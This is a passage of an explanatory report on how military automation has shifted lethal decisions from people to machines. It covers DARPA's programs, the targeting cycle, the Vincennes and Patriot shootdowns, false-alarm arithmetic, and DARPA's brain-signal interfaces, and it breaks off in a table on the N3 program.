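# Military robots, cyborg insects and human-machine teams, and the automation of lethal decisions

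## What these programs are and how a lethal decision is made

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early, risky military research for the US Department of Defense. Since the 1980s, DARPA and other military bodies have funded computers that advise commanders, robots that drive and walk, living insects steered through attached electronics, devices that read brain signals, and aircraft meant to fight beside a human pilot. Since 2017, armed forces have also used artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend targets. These projects have little in common as engineering, but they all raise the question of how much of a decision to kill has passed from a person to a machine.

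### Research programs and fielded weapons

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The agency runs no laboratories, and about 100 program managers commission the work from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) puts industry's share of the work at 62 percent and universities' at 18 percent in fiscal year 2020. Managers usually stay three to five years, and DARPA generally funds an idea for about as long, which is enough time to find out whether it is feasible. If a project looks hopeless, the manager can end it and move the money. DARPA gives its budget for fiscal year 2026 as $4.322 billion.

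DARPA expects many of its projects to fail. Every program begins with eight questions, which the agency calls the Heilmeier Catechism. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, the agency uses them to determine whether the risk is worth taking. The Congressional Research Service recounts several failures, including a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the jungles of Vietnam. A DARPA director called it a "damn fool" project and canceled it before Congress could ask about it.

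A successful DARPA demonstration is still a long way from a fielded system, which troops train on, maintain and use under orders. The Pentagon sorts its research spending into numbered stages, and DARPA pays only for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. One of the armed services has to take over the project for the later stages, in which engineers build component prototypes and then develop the complete system. Often none does, because the technology may threaten the way a service already works or fit no service's mission. The Air Force at first resisted even stealth aircraft.

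The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not reliably determine how often the handover succeeds. Its *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) looked at 150 programs that DARPA had completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but DARPA had defined and recorded the outcomes inconsistently. GAO concluded that DARPA treats the handover as a secondary priority. In ten programs that GAO studied closely, the two factors that mattered most to success were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA has a sustained interest. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a news report on the audit, describes the "valley of death" in which many projects end because buyers want a more mature technology than the research side is willing to pay for.

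Film of a DARPA robot is good evidence of what the machine did in a test, but weak evidence of what any armed force lets machines do. DARPA and the armed forces do share people and ideas. For example, Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, was earlier chief engineer of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military intelligence and targeting.

### One strike, step by step

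The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. Armed forces divide it differently. The US joint doctrine *JP 3-60* (2018) lists five steps for attacks at short notice: find, fix, track, target and engage. To "fix" a target is to determine its location. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech in which the Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface, though "engage" and "assess" came later.

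In a hypothetical case, rockets hit an army's supply road every night, and the commander orders the staff to find and destroy the launchers. That order is already part of the lethal decision because it determines what everyone will look for.

A drone films the farmland along the road for three days to find possible targets. Analysts cannot watch all the footage carefully, so software scans it and marks each vehicle of roughly the right size. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes how such software can also draw on satellite images, communications, sound recordings and biometric data. One truck appears repeatedly, always under the trees beside the same barn.

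Next the staff must identify the truck. An analyst enlarges the pictures, requests data from another sensor and reads any available intelligence about the farm. Software can compare the truck's outline with stored images of launchers, compare its movements with those of vehicles already under suspicion, and produce a score. It can also mark a person as a possible target because his daily habits resemble those of other suspects. In both cases the score measures resemblance, and nobody has yet seen a rocket under the truck's tarpaulin.

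Then comes the law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what an armed force may attack, and three of its principles bear on the truck:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and never at civilians or civilian property. If the truck carries hay, it is off limits.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, attackers must hold back if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. A family asleep in the barn does not make the strike unlawful automatically. The commander has to weigh their lives against the value of silencing one launcher, and the law supplies no exchange rate.
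- Precautions in attack: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. They might look again, choose a smaller bomb, wait until the truck is on an empty road, or call the strike off.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains these rules, and customary law applies them to states that never joined it. The commander makes the judgment, usually with advice from a military lawyer. Software can estimate the blast, count nearby buildings, map the water and power lines that a bomb might cut, and compare munitions. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. These tools can give the commander better information, but someone still has to decide how much civilian harm attacking a launcher would justify.

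The file now goes for approval to the commander or an officer authorized to act for the commander. That person sees a picture, a score, an estimate of the civilians present and a proposed weapon, and says yes, no or wait. By this point software may have ranked the truck above forty other candidates. The ranking affects which files the officer opens first, and perhaps which ones the officer never opens.

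Before the attack, software can track the truck, warn the staff if it moves, and suggest which aircraft is free. An aircrew then releases the bomb. Afterwards the drone returns, and analysts assess what the bomb destroyed and whom it hurt, perhaps with a program that compares images from before and after. This assessment may reveal a mistaken identification, but it may miss the mistake if people check only whether the truck is gone.

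In practice, these steps overlap and repeat, and many people share them. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where the staff has time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where it finds or selects the target too late for that. If the truck's engine starts and the crew has four minutes, the staff must go through the same checks in that time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot legally use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

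### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It does this by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored target profile. A weapon of any shape can qualify. A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and fires, while some writers count the landmine as one, although it contains no AI. The news outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that autonomous weapons differ from others because the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will hit, or when and where.

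A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person recommendations, such as a list of targets, which the person may accept or reject. Older systems follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input, as when they calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and even specialists often struggle to explain how a given input led to a given output. The category is very wide. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. This division is useful because software that sorts a week of drone footage leaves more of the choice to people than software that gives them a target's name. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software helps.

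A person "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack, but the machine goes ahead if the person does nothing. The same equipment can allow either arrangement. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. An operator who supervises auto-fire, ready to override it, is on the loop.

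Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and machines that respond to each other. For example, a pilot might send an uncrewed aircraft ahead to scout. If it detects a radar, the pilot changes course and the aircraft adjusts its own path in response. The term does not specify who decides to fire, so a person may be in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) simplify the targeting cycle to four phases and show where both technologies fit.

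| Phase | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | No role | Little direct use so far; war games may have an indirect influence |
| Identifying targets and choosing means | No role | Nominates and ranks targets, helps plan attacks, may estimate civilian harm |
| Carrying out the mission | Identifies, selects and attacks | Locates and tracks targets, suggests weapons |
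| Assessing the result | No role | Helps judge the damage |

In their terms, an autonomous weapon "executes" a targeting decision and a decision-support system "facilitates" one. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher will attack the truck unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This is an argument in principle for decision support, but the software is used in far more of the targeting cycle than the weapon is, including the long stretch before anyone thinks of firing.

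### Two routes to an automated decision

A lethal decision can pass to a machine when the machine acts on its own, or when it selects a target and frames the choice for a person to approve.

Suppose the commander in the invented case sends up an autonomous weapon to circle over ten square kilometres for two hours and attack whatever fits its profile of a launcher. People have chosen the kind of target, the area and the time, but nobody has decided to attack this truck. The legal judgment also has to be made before release, so it can be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. If a family drives into the area an hour after release, nobody makes that judgment again.

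Suppose instead that the officer sits at a screen with a list of targets, each with a score, a short summary and a civilian estimate, and clears them at a rate of one a minute. The officer approves every strike, but software chose which trucks reached the list and supplied nearly everything the officer knows about them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, the operator's oversight becomes nominal and the decision-support system effectively works as an autonomous weapon. How close a given headquarters comes to that depends on how long the officer has, whether the officer can view the original footage, and whether the officer can challenge or correct the output.

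Long before computers, staff officers drew up target lists for commanders to approve, and no general inspected every photograph. The fair comparison for targeting software is therefore an ordinary, fallible staff. Software may do better in some respects, for instance by flagging a clinic that a tired analyst missed. But a commander can ask an analyst why a truck is on the list and get reasons, which many learning systems cannot supply in a usable form. Software also produces candidate targets faster than people can check them.

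Diplomats have focused mostly on machines that act, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also covers. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires a person to understand and direct an attack, not merely start or approve it. Read literally, that standard would also apply to the officer at the screen.

Whether the officer's approval amounts to a decision depends partly on psychology. Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst with this bias notices what looks like a hay rake behind the truck but trusts the machine's high score instead. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer whose software mistook a tractor for a launcher last week may dismiss its warning today that there are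 people in the barn. Either error can get the family killed, and keeping a person in the loop protects them only if that person can tell good advice from bad.

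## 1983 to 2003: DARPA's first battle computers and the first automated shootdowns

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) began an early attempt to put AI into battlefield decisions. It planned for computers that could see, understand speech and reason about a battle. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal year 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. The stated purpose was to help American forces hold out against larger ones.

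DARPA complained that existing military computers could not handle unexpected situations. It gave the example of an aircraft-tracking radar in a recent conflict. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could change the program. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and fly it out, which took several days.

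The proposed remedy was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules. For example, a vehicle's rule might be to look for another route if the slope ahead is too steep. The program "fires" a rule when it checks the rule against the situation and responds. Unlike most software of the time, an expert system could show users the reasoning behind its conclusions, and programmers could change its rules quickly. In 1983 a typical system had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second.

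### The three applications

DARPA chose three military applications to "pull" the research along. They accounted for only $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years. Most of the rest was for chips, computer designs and general-purpose software.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to scout by driving up to 50 km across open country at up to 60 km/h, then identifying targets and reporting them. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would need 6,500 rules firing 7,000 times a second, roughly a hundred times the speed of existing expert systems. Vision was even more demanding, requiring 10 to 100 billion instructions a second when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. All the hardware had to fit in the vehicle and run on less than a kilowatt.

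The contractor Martin Marietta built a $900,000 prototype. Time magazine reported that the prototype confused shadows and logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. In 1987 researchers from Hughes got it to cross about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h, a twentieth of the planned top speed. Robots could not drive a long desert course until the 2000s.

The Pilot's Associate was meant to help pilots whose cockpits gave them more data and switches than they could handle in combat. It would talk with the pilot, monitor the aircraft's systems, and take over routine chores. If the wing was damaged, for example, it might adjust the controls to the sensitivity the pilot preferred. It would also offer tactical advice from experienced pilots to those on their first day of combat. Monitoring power, electrics and hydraulics alone could take several thousand rules.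 According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, one of the program's speech benchmarks was to understand 500 words in a noisy environment. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas built versions for flight simulators, but the work ended in the early 1990s without a fielded product.

The battle-management system was for the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would display the enemy's forces and list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood. It would then generate courses of action, simulate each one, and explain which looked best under criteria that included damage to the enemy and the rules of engagement. The commander would choose, and the software would write and distribute the orders. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules. The Navy got a narrower and more useful expert system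 called FRESH. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, FRESH tracked the readiness of ships and proposed replacements when one dropped out.

Of the three, battle management would have come closest to the decision of whom to attack, though it was the only one that didn't involve a vehicle or an aircraft. Like a ranked target list, it would have shaped which options the commander saw. DARPA also wrote openly of launching "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on attack missions, and listed weapons delivery among the possible jobs for a land vehicle. It expected that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because there would be so little time to react.

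### The objections of 1984

That passage on missile defence alarmed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that computer scientists in California had started in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with DARPA's money. In 1984 he, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published the group's assessment of Strategic Computing.

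Both sides agreed that battle is unpredictable and that existing computers handle unpredictable events badly. DARPA concluded that the military needed more intelligent computers. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that an AI program also depends on what its designers anticipate, and can act inappropriately when something unexpected happens. A program with 20,000 rules covers more situations than one with 2,000, but its designers still cannot anticipate every situation, and no one can test it in a real nuclear war before relying on it. The group therefore opposed using such systems for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

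DARPA argued that the program's applications would test the technology at a realistic scale and expose failures that did not appear in small laboratory models. It said that expert systems could show how they reached their conclusions, and that people could update the systems' rules quickly when an enemy changed tactics. Machines would take over complex tasks so that people could concentrate on setting objectives and making judgments.

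This answer is reasonable for a scouting vehicle, which can get stuck, come home and receive a new rule, but it is much weaker for missile defence. Quick repair would have helped the radar crew in DARPA's own example, but only after they had lost the four planes. A person who has no time to weigh a decision also has no time to read an explanation. DARPA acknowledged part of the difficulty, noting that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into hostilities and the rules of engagement changed.

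### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Automation failed before the new generation of computers arrived. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data and many operators' button presses. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these records with the crew's recollections, minute by minute.

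| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III only, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing ever since takeoff | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The crew was already suspicious before the airliner appeared on radar. Standing guidance in the Gulf was to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. F-14s had also recently moved to Bandar Abbas. So when the airliner appeared, the operator labeled it an assumed enemy.

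An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. The airliner's transponder answered correctly in Mode III, but the ship's identification supervisor, querying through a separate device, saw one Mode II reply and announced an F-14. That reply most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's device listened at a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand to follow a plane. It was probably still set to the airfield's distance, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal farther than normal. Other operators repeated the report over the internal radio circuit, and one of them tagged the track as an F-14 on the big screen.

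One officer saw the plane climbing slowly, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the plane turned away, but he held off when it reached that distance.

Then a petty officer began to report, at every gap in the radio traffic, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the opposite. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the altitude on a small readout in front of him, but passed the report on without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he considered reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he watched could not show altitude in real time. The ship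 had just made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots that threw books and loose equipment across the room.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case proposed the term "scenario fulfillment" for when a person who is already certain of what is happening may reject data that do not fit. This explains the petty officer's behavior fairly well, but not why nobody with authority checked a number that several people could see.

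Rogers turned the firing key himself; Aegis neither chose the airliner nor fired at it. The missile operator pressed a button to request radar guidance 23 times without success, because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization and kept pressing the wrong key. The coordinator had qualified only through on-the-job training. Unfamiliar controls delayed the launch slightly, but nobody used the delay to check the target again.

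Senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive by itself, because the plane was still low enough to attack and was not answering warnings. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he had been told, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would be disciplined, and that the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

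Evidence from a second American ship weakens Crowe's argument that the circumstances left little room for another conclusion. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the plane was not a threat, given its path, the absence of military radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew took it for a civilian flight. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was under less pressure, as the plane was not heading for it and it was not in a gunfight, but its crew had similar information and reached the right conclusion.

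According to the official investigation, the Vincennes's Aegis system measured the aircraft's height, speed and position correctly but could not determine its type, and the F-14 label in the system came from the crew. This contradicts *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion and states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The crew also believed the stray Mode II reply, an instrument reading that fit their view of the aircraft. The case is better evidence about displays, stress and selective attention than about distrust of a computer's recommendation.

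### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system automates more than Aegis did that morning, because its computer also classifies each track by comparing features such as speed, height and flight path with stored profiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

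The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with eight successful engagements of Iraqi missiles and a ninth probable one. The U.S. Army (2004) claimed all nine. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

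The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because it drew on the many types that exist around the world. The Tornado's flight path matched that profile as the jet descended toward its base in Kuwait. The inquiry thought the profile should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic query, so the crew had no signal to contradict the computer. They had about a minute to decide, and their instructions were to fire at an anti-radiation missile at once unless they could show that it was a false target. They fired, but the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

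The Defense Science Board found the same weaknesses across the whole force. The American system for telling friend from foe by coded radio signals "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and will to fix it. Air-defence units also shared much less information than commanders assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers expected, when people would be too slow to judge each track, but it suited Iraq poorly, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

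John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews for the Army after the shootdowns. He traced the problem to two decisions the Army had made long before the war. It had automated Patriot's control functions without working out what the remaining human job required, and it had then trained crews in routine drills that did not give them the expertise to supervise the automation. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is hard, and a soldier who has never practised catching its mistakes is unlikely to catch one during a one-minute alarm. The British inquiry also found a problem with training. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but only on generic threats, and had not been taught about the specific threats in Iraq or how to recognize a false alarm.

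### Why a tiny error rate was too high

The Defense Science Board's figures show that a system can classify almost everything correctly and still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot engaged nine missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

Suppose Patriot recognizes all nine missiles and has one chance to misidentify each of the 41,000 friendly flights. If the probability of calling a friendly aircraft a missile is *p*, the expected number of false missile labels is 41,000 × *p*. The share of all "missile" labels that belong to friendly aircraft is 41,000*p* / (41,000*p* + 9).

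| Chance of mislabelling a friendly flight | Friendly flights labelled as missiles | Share of "missile" labels that are friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

In the middle row, the software correctly identifies 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft. But when it labels something a missile, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the object is a friendly aircraft. The operator needs the second number, and the first is a poor guide to it when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

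The assumption of one chance per flight also understates Patriot's opportunities for error. There were about 60 fire units, and several of them might detect the same aircraft. If every unit had detected every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, opportunities for error, and a failure rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three mislabelled aircraft. This is an upper bound, because no unit could cover the whole war and mistakes about the same plane are not independent. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions".

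In fact, two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Mislabelling may have been more common, since a wrong label does not always lead to a launch. Tightening the profiles would reduce false alarms but raise the chance of missing a real missile, and commanders feared that Iraq's missiles carried chemical warheads. People had made that trade-off years earlier, when they wrote the profiles for a different war.

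### Opposite mistakes

The Vincennes crew set aside correct data, while the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification. If the Navy had responded to the Vincennes shootdown by simply teaching sailors to believe the computer, it would have taught them the habit that failed the Patriot crews 15 years later. Teaching the Army's Patriot operators to rely on their own reading of the situation would likewise have encouraged the mistake that the petty officer made on the Vincennes.

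The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. Of these, control is the easiest to provide and probably the least useful by itself. Rogers had full control when he gave the order that killed 290 people, but the screen he was watching did not show the aircraft's altitude, and he had no subordinate who would check it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have held fire, but they had no second source of information that might have given them a reason to. Experiments in the 2020s have tried to measure when people accept or reject a machine's advice.

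Better displays and links to other radars would have helped in both cases, but the crews would still have had only about a minute to decide. Waiting for more information would have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew would have lost their radar and perhaps their lives.

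## From 2001: programs that read the operator's brain signals

The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on their consoles and failed to take it in. From 2001 DARPA tried a new way to help operators in that position, by funding sensors that read their bodies and brains so that a machine could adjust to the operator or act on what the operator had noticed.

DARPA hoped to get around the limits on how much information people can absorb at once and how quickly they can report what they have seen. In *Development of a Game with a Purpose* (2019), an experiment with a video game, players' brains responded to a target about 400 milliseconds after it appeared, and the players squeezed a switch at about 500 milliseconds. Saving a tenth of a second would have made no difference to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. The better argument for reading brain signals is that an analyst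 can look at several photographs a second but cannot comfortably report on them at that speed.

### Augmented Cognition

The first program, Augmented Cognition, began in 2001 and, according to the military communications association AFCEA, had four phases. It aimed to measure how hard a person's mind was working and adjust the display accordingly. The main instrument was the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers also measured pupil size, heart rate, sweat and posture. In the first phase, 11 research groups tested 20 such gauges on people playing a warship commander in a simulation, and 11 of the gauges detected changes in mental activity.

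In the second phase, four companies built systems that acted on the readings. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) describes the results.

| Company | User | What the system did under overload | Claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Infantry soldier | Sent low-priority messages to a tablet computer for later | 100% in understanding messages |
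| DaimlerChrysler | Driver of an armored vehicle | Switched information between sound and sight, or delayed it | 108% in handling spoken information |
| Lockheed Martin | Coordinator of Tomahawk missile strikes | Held back non-critical alerts | 642% in assigning missiles to new targets |
| Boeing | Operator of several combat drones | Simplified the map and pointed to the most urgent task | 241% in taking in many pieces of information |

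Morrison and colleagues call this phase "an unqualified success", but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. DaimlerChrysler tested five drivers and Lockheed Martin 15 volunteers. A gain of 642 percent means people did more than seven times as well as before, which is easiest when they did very badly at first.

The companies also compared people who had the aid with people who had none, so the results do not show how much the brain reading contributed. One of Honeywell's aids was a belt that vibrated on the side the soldier should walk toward. Soldiers who wore it were far better at avoiding the enemy, but such a belt might help anyone, overloaded or not. A stricter test would have compared aids switched on according to brain readings with aids switched on at random times. Timing may still matter, since Morrison and colleagues say that soldiers who used the aids continuously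 would lose track of their surroundings.

The Tomahawk system came closest to a lethal decision. The coordinator still matched missiles to targets, but software decided which alerts could wait. Its designers had to define "non-critical" in advance, so a message that a bus had stopped beside the target would count as critical only if they had thought of it. DARPA also wanted one person eventually to do the job of three, which would leave fewer people to notice a bad assignment.

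In 2007, Honeywell tested its system in a mock battle at Fort Dix, New Jersey, where one squad leader wore EEG sensors under his helmet (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2009, *Augmented Cognition Transition*). Reviewers watched video of his six-hour mission and picked out four periods, 31 minutes in all, when his workload was clearly high or low. It was low when he was waiting or sitting quietly, and high when he was planning the attack or positioning his men and firing. The software distinguished the high periods from the low ones with more than 80 percent accuracy.

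This was a respectable result for EEG on a moving soldier, but the test was an easy version of the problem. The team trained and tested the software on the same mission. The reviewers excluded periods when the workload was changing, which is when a warning would be most useful. Accuracy improved as the team smoothed the readings over longer periods, up to a minute, but smoothing delays the answer.

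By then the software could also display the soldier's workload to a commander, leaving the commander to decide whether to hold back a message. When DARPA's program ended, the Army continued the work but, according to AFCEA's *Army Uses Advanced Systems to Understand What Soldiers Know*, shifted toward collecting data in training. The Army's manager, Henry Girolamo, said that before any deployment, experts had to decide whether the readings were good enough to change how commanders communicate with their team leaders. *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* was harsher, concluding that the approach could not become operational without better sensors. Augmented Cognition produced demonstrations and an Army research program, and its future was still undecided at the end of AFCEA's account.

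### A camera that uses the viewer's brain

The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), which DARPA launched in 2008, used EEG to find out what a person had seen. It relied on the P300, a wave of positive voltage that rises over the back of the head roughly 300 milliseconds after someone sees a rare item they are watching for. *EEGNet* (2016), which introduced a widely applicable program for classifying EEG, describes the P300 as one of the strongest signals that EEG can pick up. The signal is stronger when targets are rarer, which suits a lookout who sees mostly empty desert.

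Researchers usually collect the signal by showing images in rapid sequence:

1. They tell the viewer what to look for, such as people or vehicles.
2. They flash images in the same spot on a screen, two or more a second.
3. Software cuts out the stretch of EEG that follows each image, typically one second long.
4. The software compares that stretch with earlier examples recorded when the viewer did or did not see a target, and gives the image a score.
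5. The images with high scores go to the top of the pile.

The viewer does not have to press anything. In the experiment behind *EEGFaceSem* (2026), participants saw 70 images in a row for half a second each and made a mental note of any match. Their averaged brain response to targets lasted from 250 to 600 milliseconds after the image appeared, so it continued after the next image was on the screen. The overlap is worse at higher speeds. Dorneich and colleagues showed satellite images, some with signs of a missile launch, at a rate of one every 200 milliseconds, so two more images would appear before a response of that length ended. The software must work out which image caused the response. A related DARPA program, Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, applied the method to overhead photographs, as its *DARPA NIA UCSD/SoCal Team Phase I Report* (2007) describes.

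CT2WS added a 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod, with a 120-degree field of view, and algorithms that picked out anything that might be a threat. A person wearing an EEG cap then viewed what the algorithms had selected. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) describes the contractor's earlier plan for a more portable device, worn on the head.

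DARPA describes the tests in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). The camera and algorithms could mistake a bird or a swaying branch for a threat, and on their own they gave 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person in the EEG cap reduced this to five. The full system recognized 91 percent of targets. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *High Resolution, Human Cognition* (2012) quotes DARPA as saying that adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100 percent.

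The drop from 810 false alarms to five came after adding a person and an EEG cap at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the cap contributed. People can easily tell a bird from a truck, and a person with an ordinary button might have removed most of the false alarms too. To isolate the cap's effect, DARPA would have to test the same person on the same images with the cap and with a button.

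Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) compares the 91 percent with 53 percent for traditional cameras. The 53 percent appears to be 100 percent minus the 47 percent miss rate that DARPA quoted for existing equipment, so it may not come from a side-by-side test.

The test conditions also differed from a night on guard. DARPA counted 2,304 "target events" an hour, more than one every two seconds. MIT Technology Review describes a participant reviewing recorded footage and gives false-alarm rates of 35 percent and 0.2 percent, which are the 810 and five false alarms divided by 2,304. Suppose a real outpost has one intruder in a ten-hour night and the system still gives five false alarms an hour. The guard would get 50 false alarms and at most one true one. That is far fewer than the 8,100 false alarms the guard would get at 810 an hour, but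 most alarms would still be false because real targets are rare, the same problem that made Patriot's labels unreliable. A guard who has dismissed 40 false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

The tests took place in desert at Yuma, Arizona, tropical terrain in Hawaii and open country in California, followed by a demonstration for Army officials in Virginia. DARPA then said it was handing the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab. This did not mean that troops would be issued with it.

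### Two-way links without surgery

The third program, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), aimed to send information into the brain as well as read signals from it. DARPA had already given volunteers control of prosthetic limbs through surgically implanted electrodes, and had funded research on steering insects by stimulating their muscles and nerves. Healthy soldiers have little reason to accept brain surgery, so DARPA (2018) announced N3 to develop a portable interface that able-bodied troops could use.

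DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* calls for a device that can read from and write to 16 separate channels within 50 milliseconds, all in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, a cube about 2.5 millimetres on each side. EEG is far less precise, because the skull and skin weaken and scatter the signals. The program manager, Al Emondi, told AFCEA that a slow link would feel like a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

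DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists the six teams the agency chose and their methods. Two of the teams planned to put something into the body without surgery, such as tiny particles that travel to the neurons.

| Team | Reading the brain | Writing to the brain | Puts something in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Particles turn neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles work in reverse | Yes |
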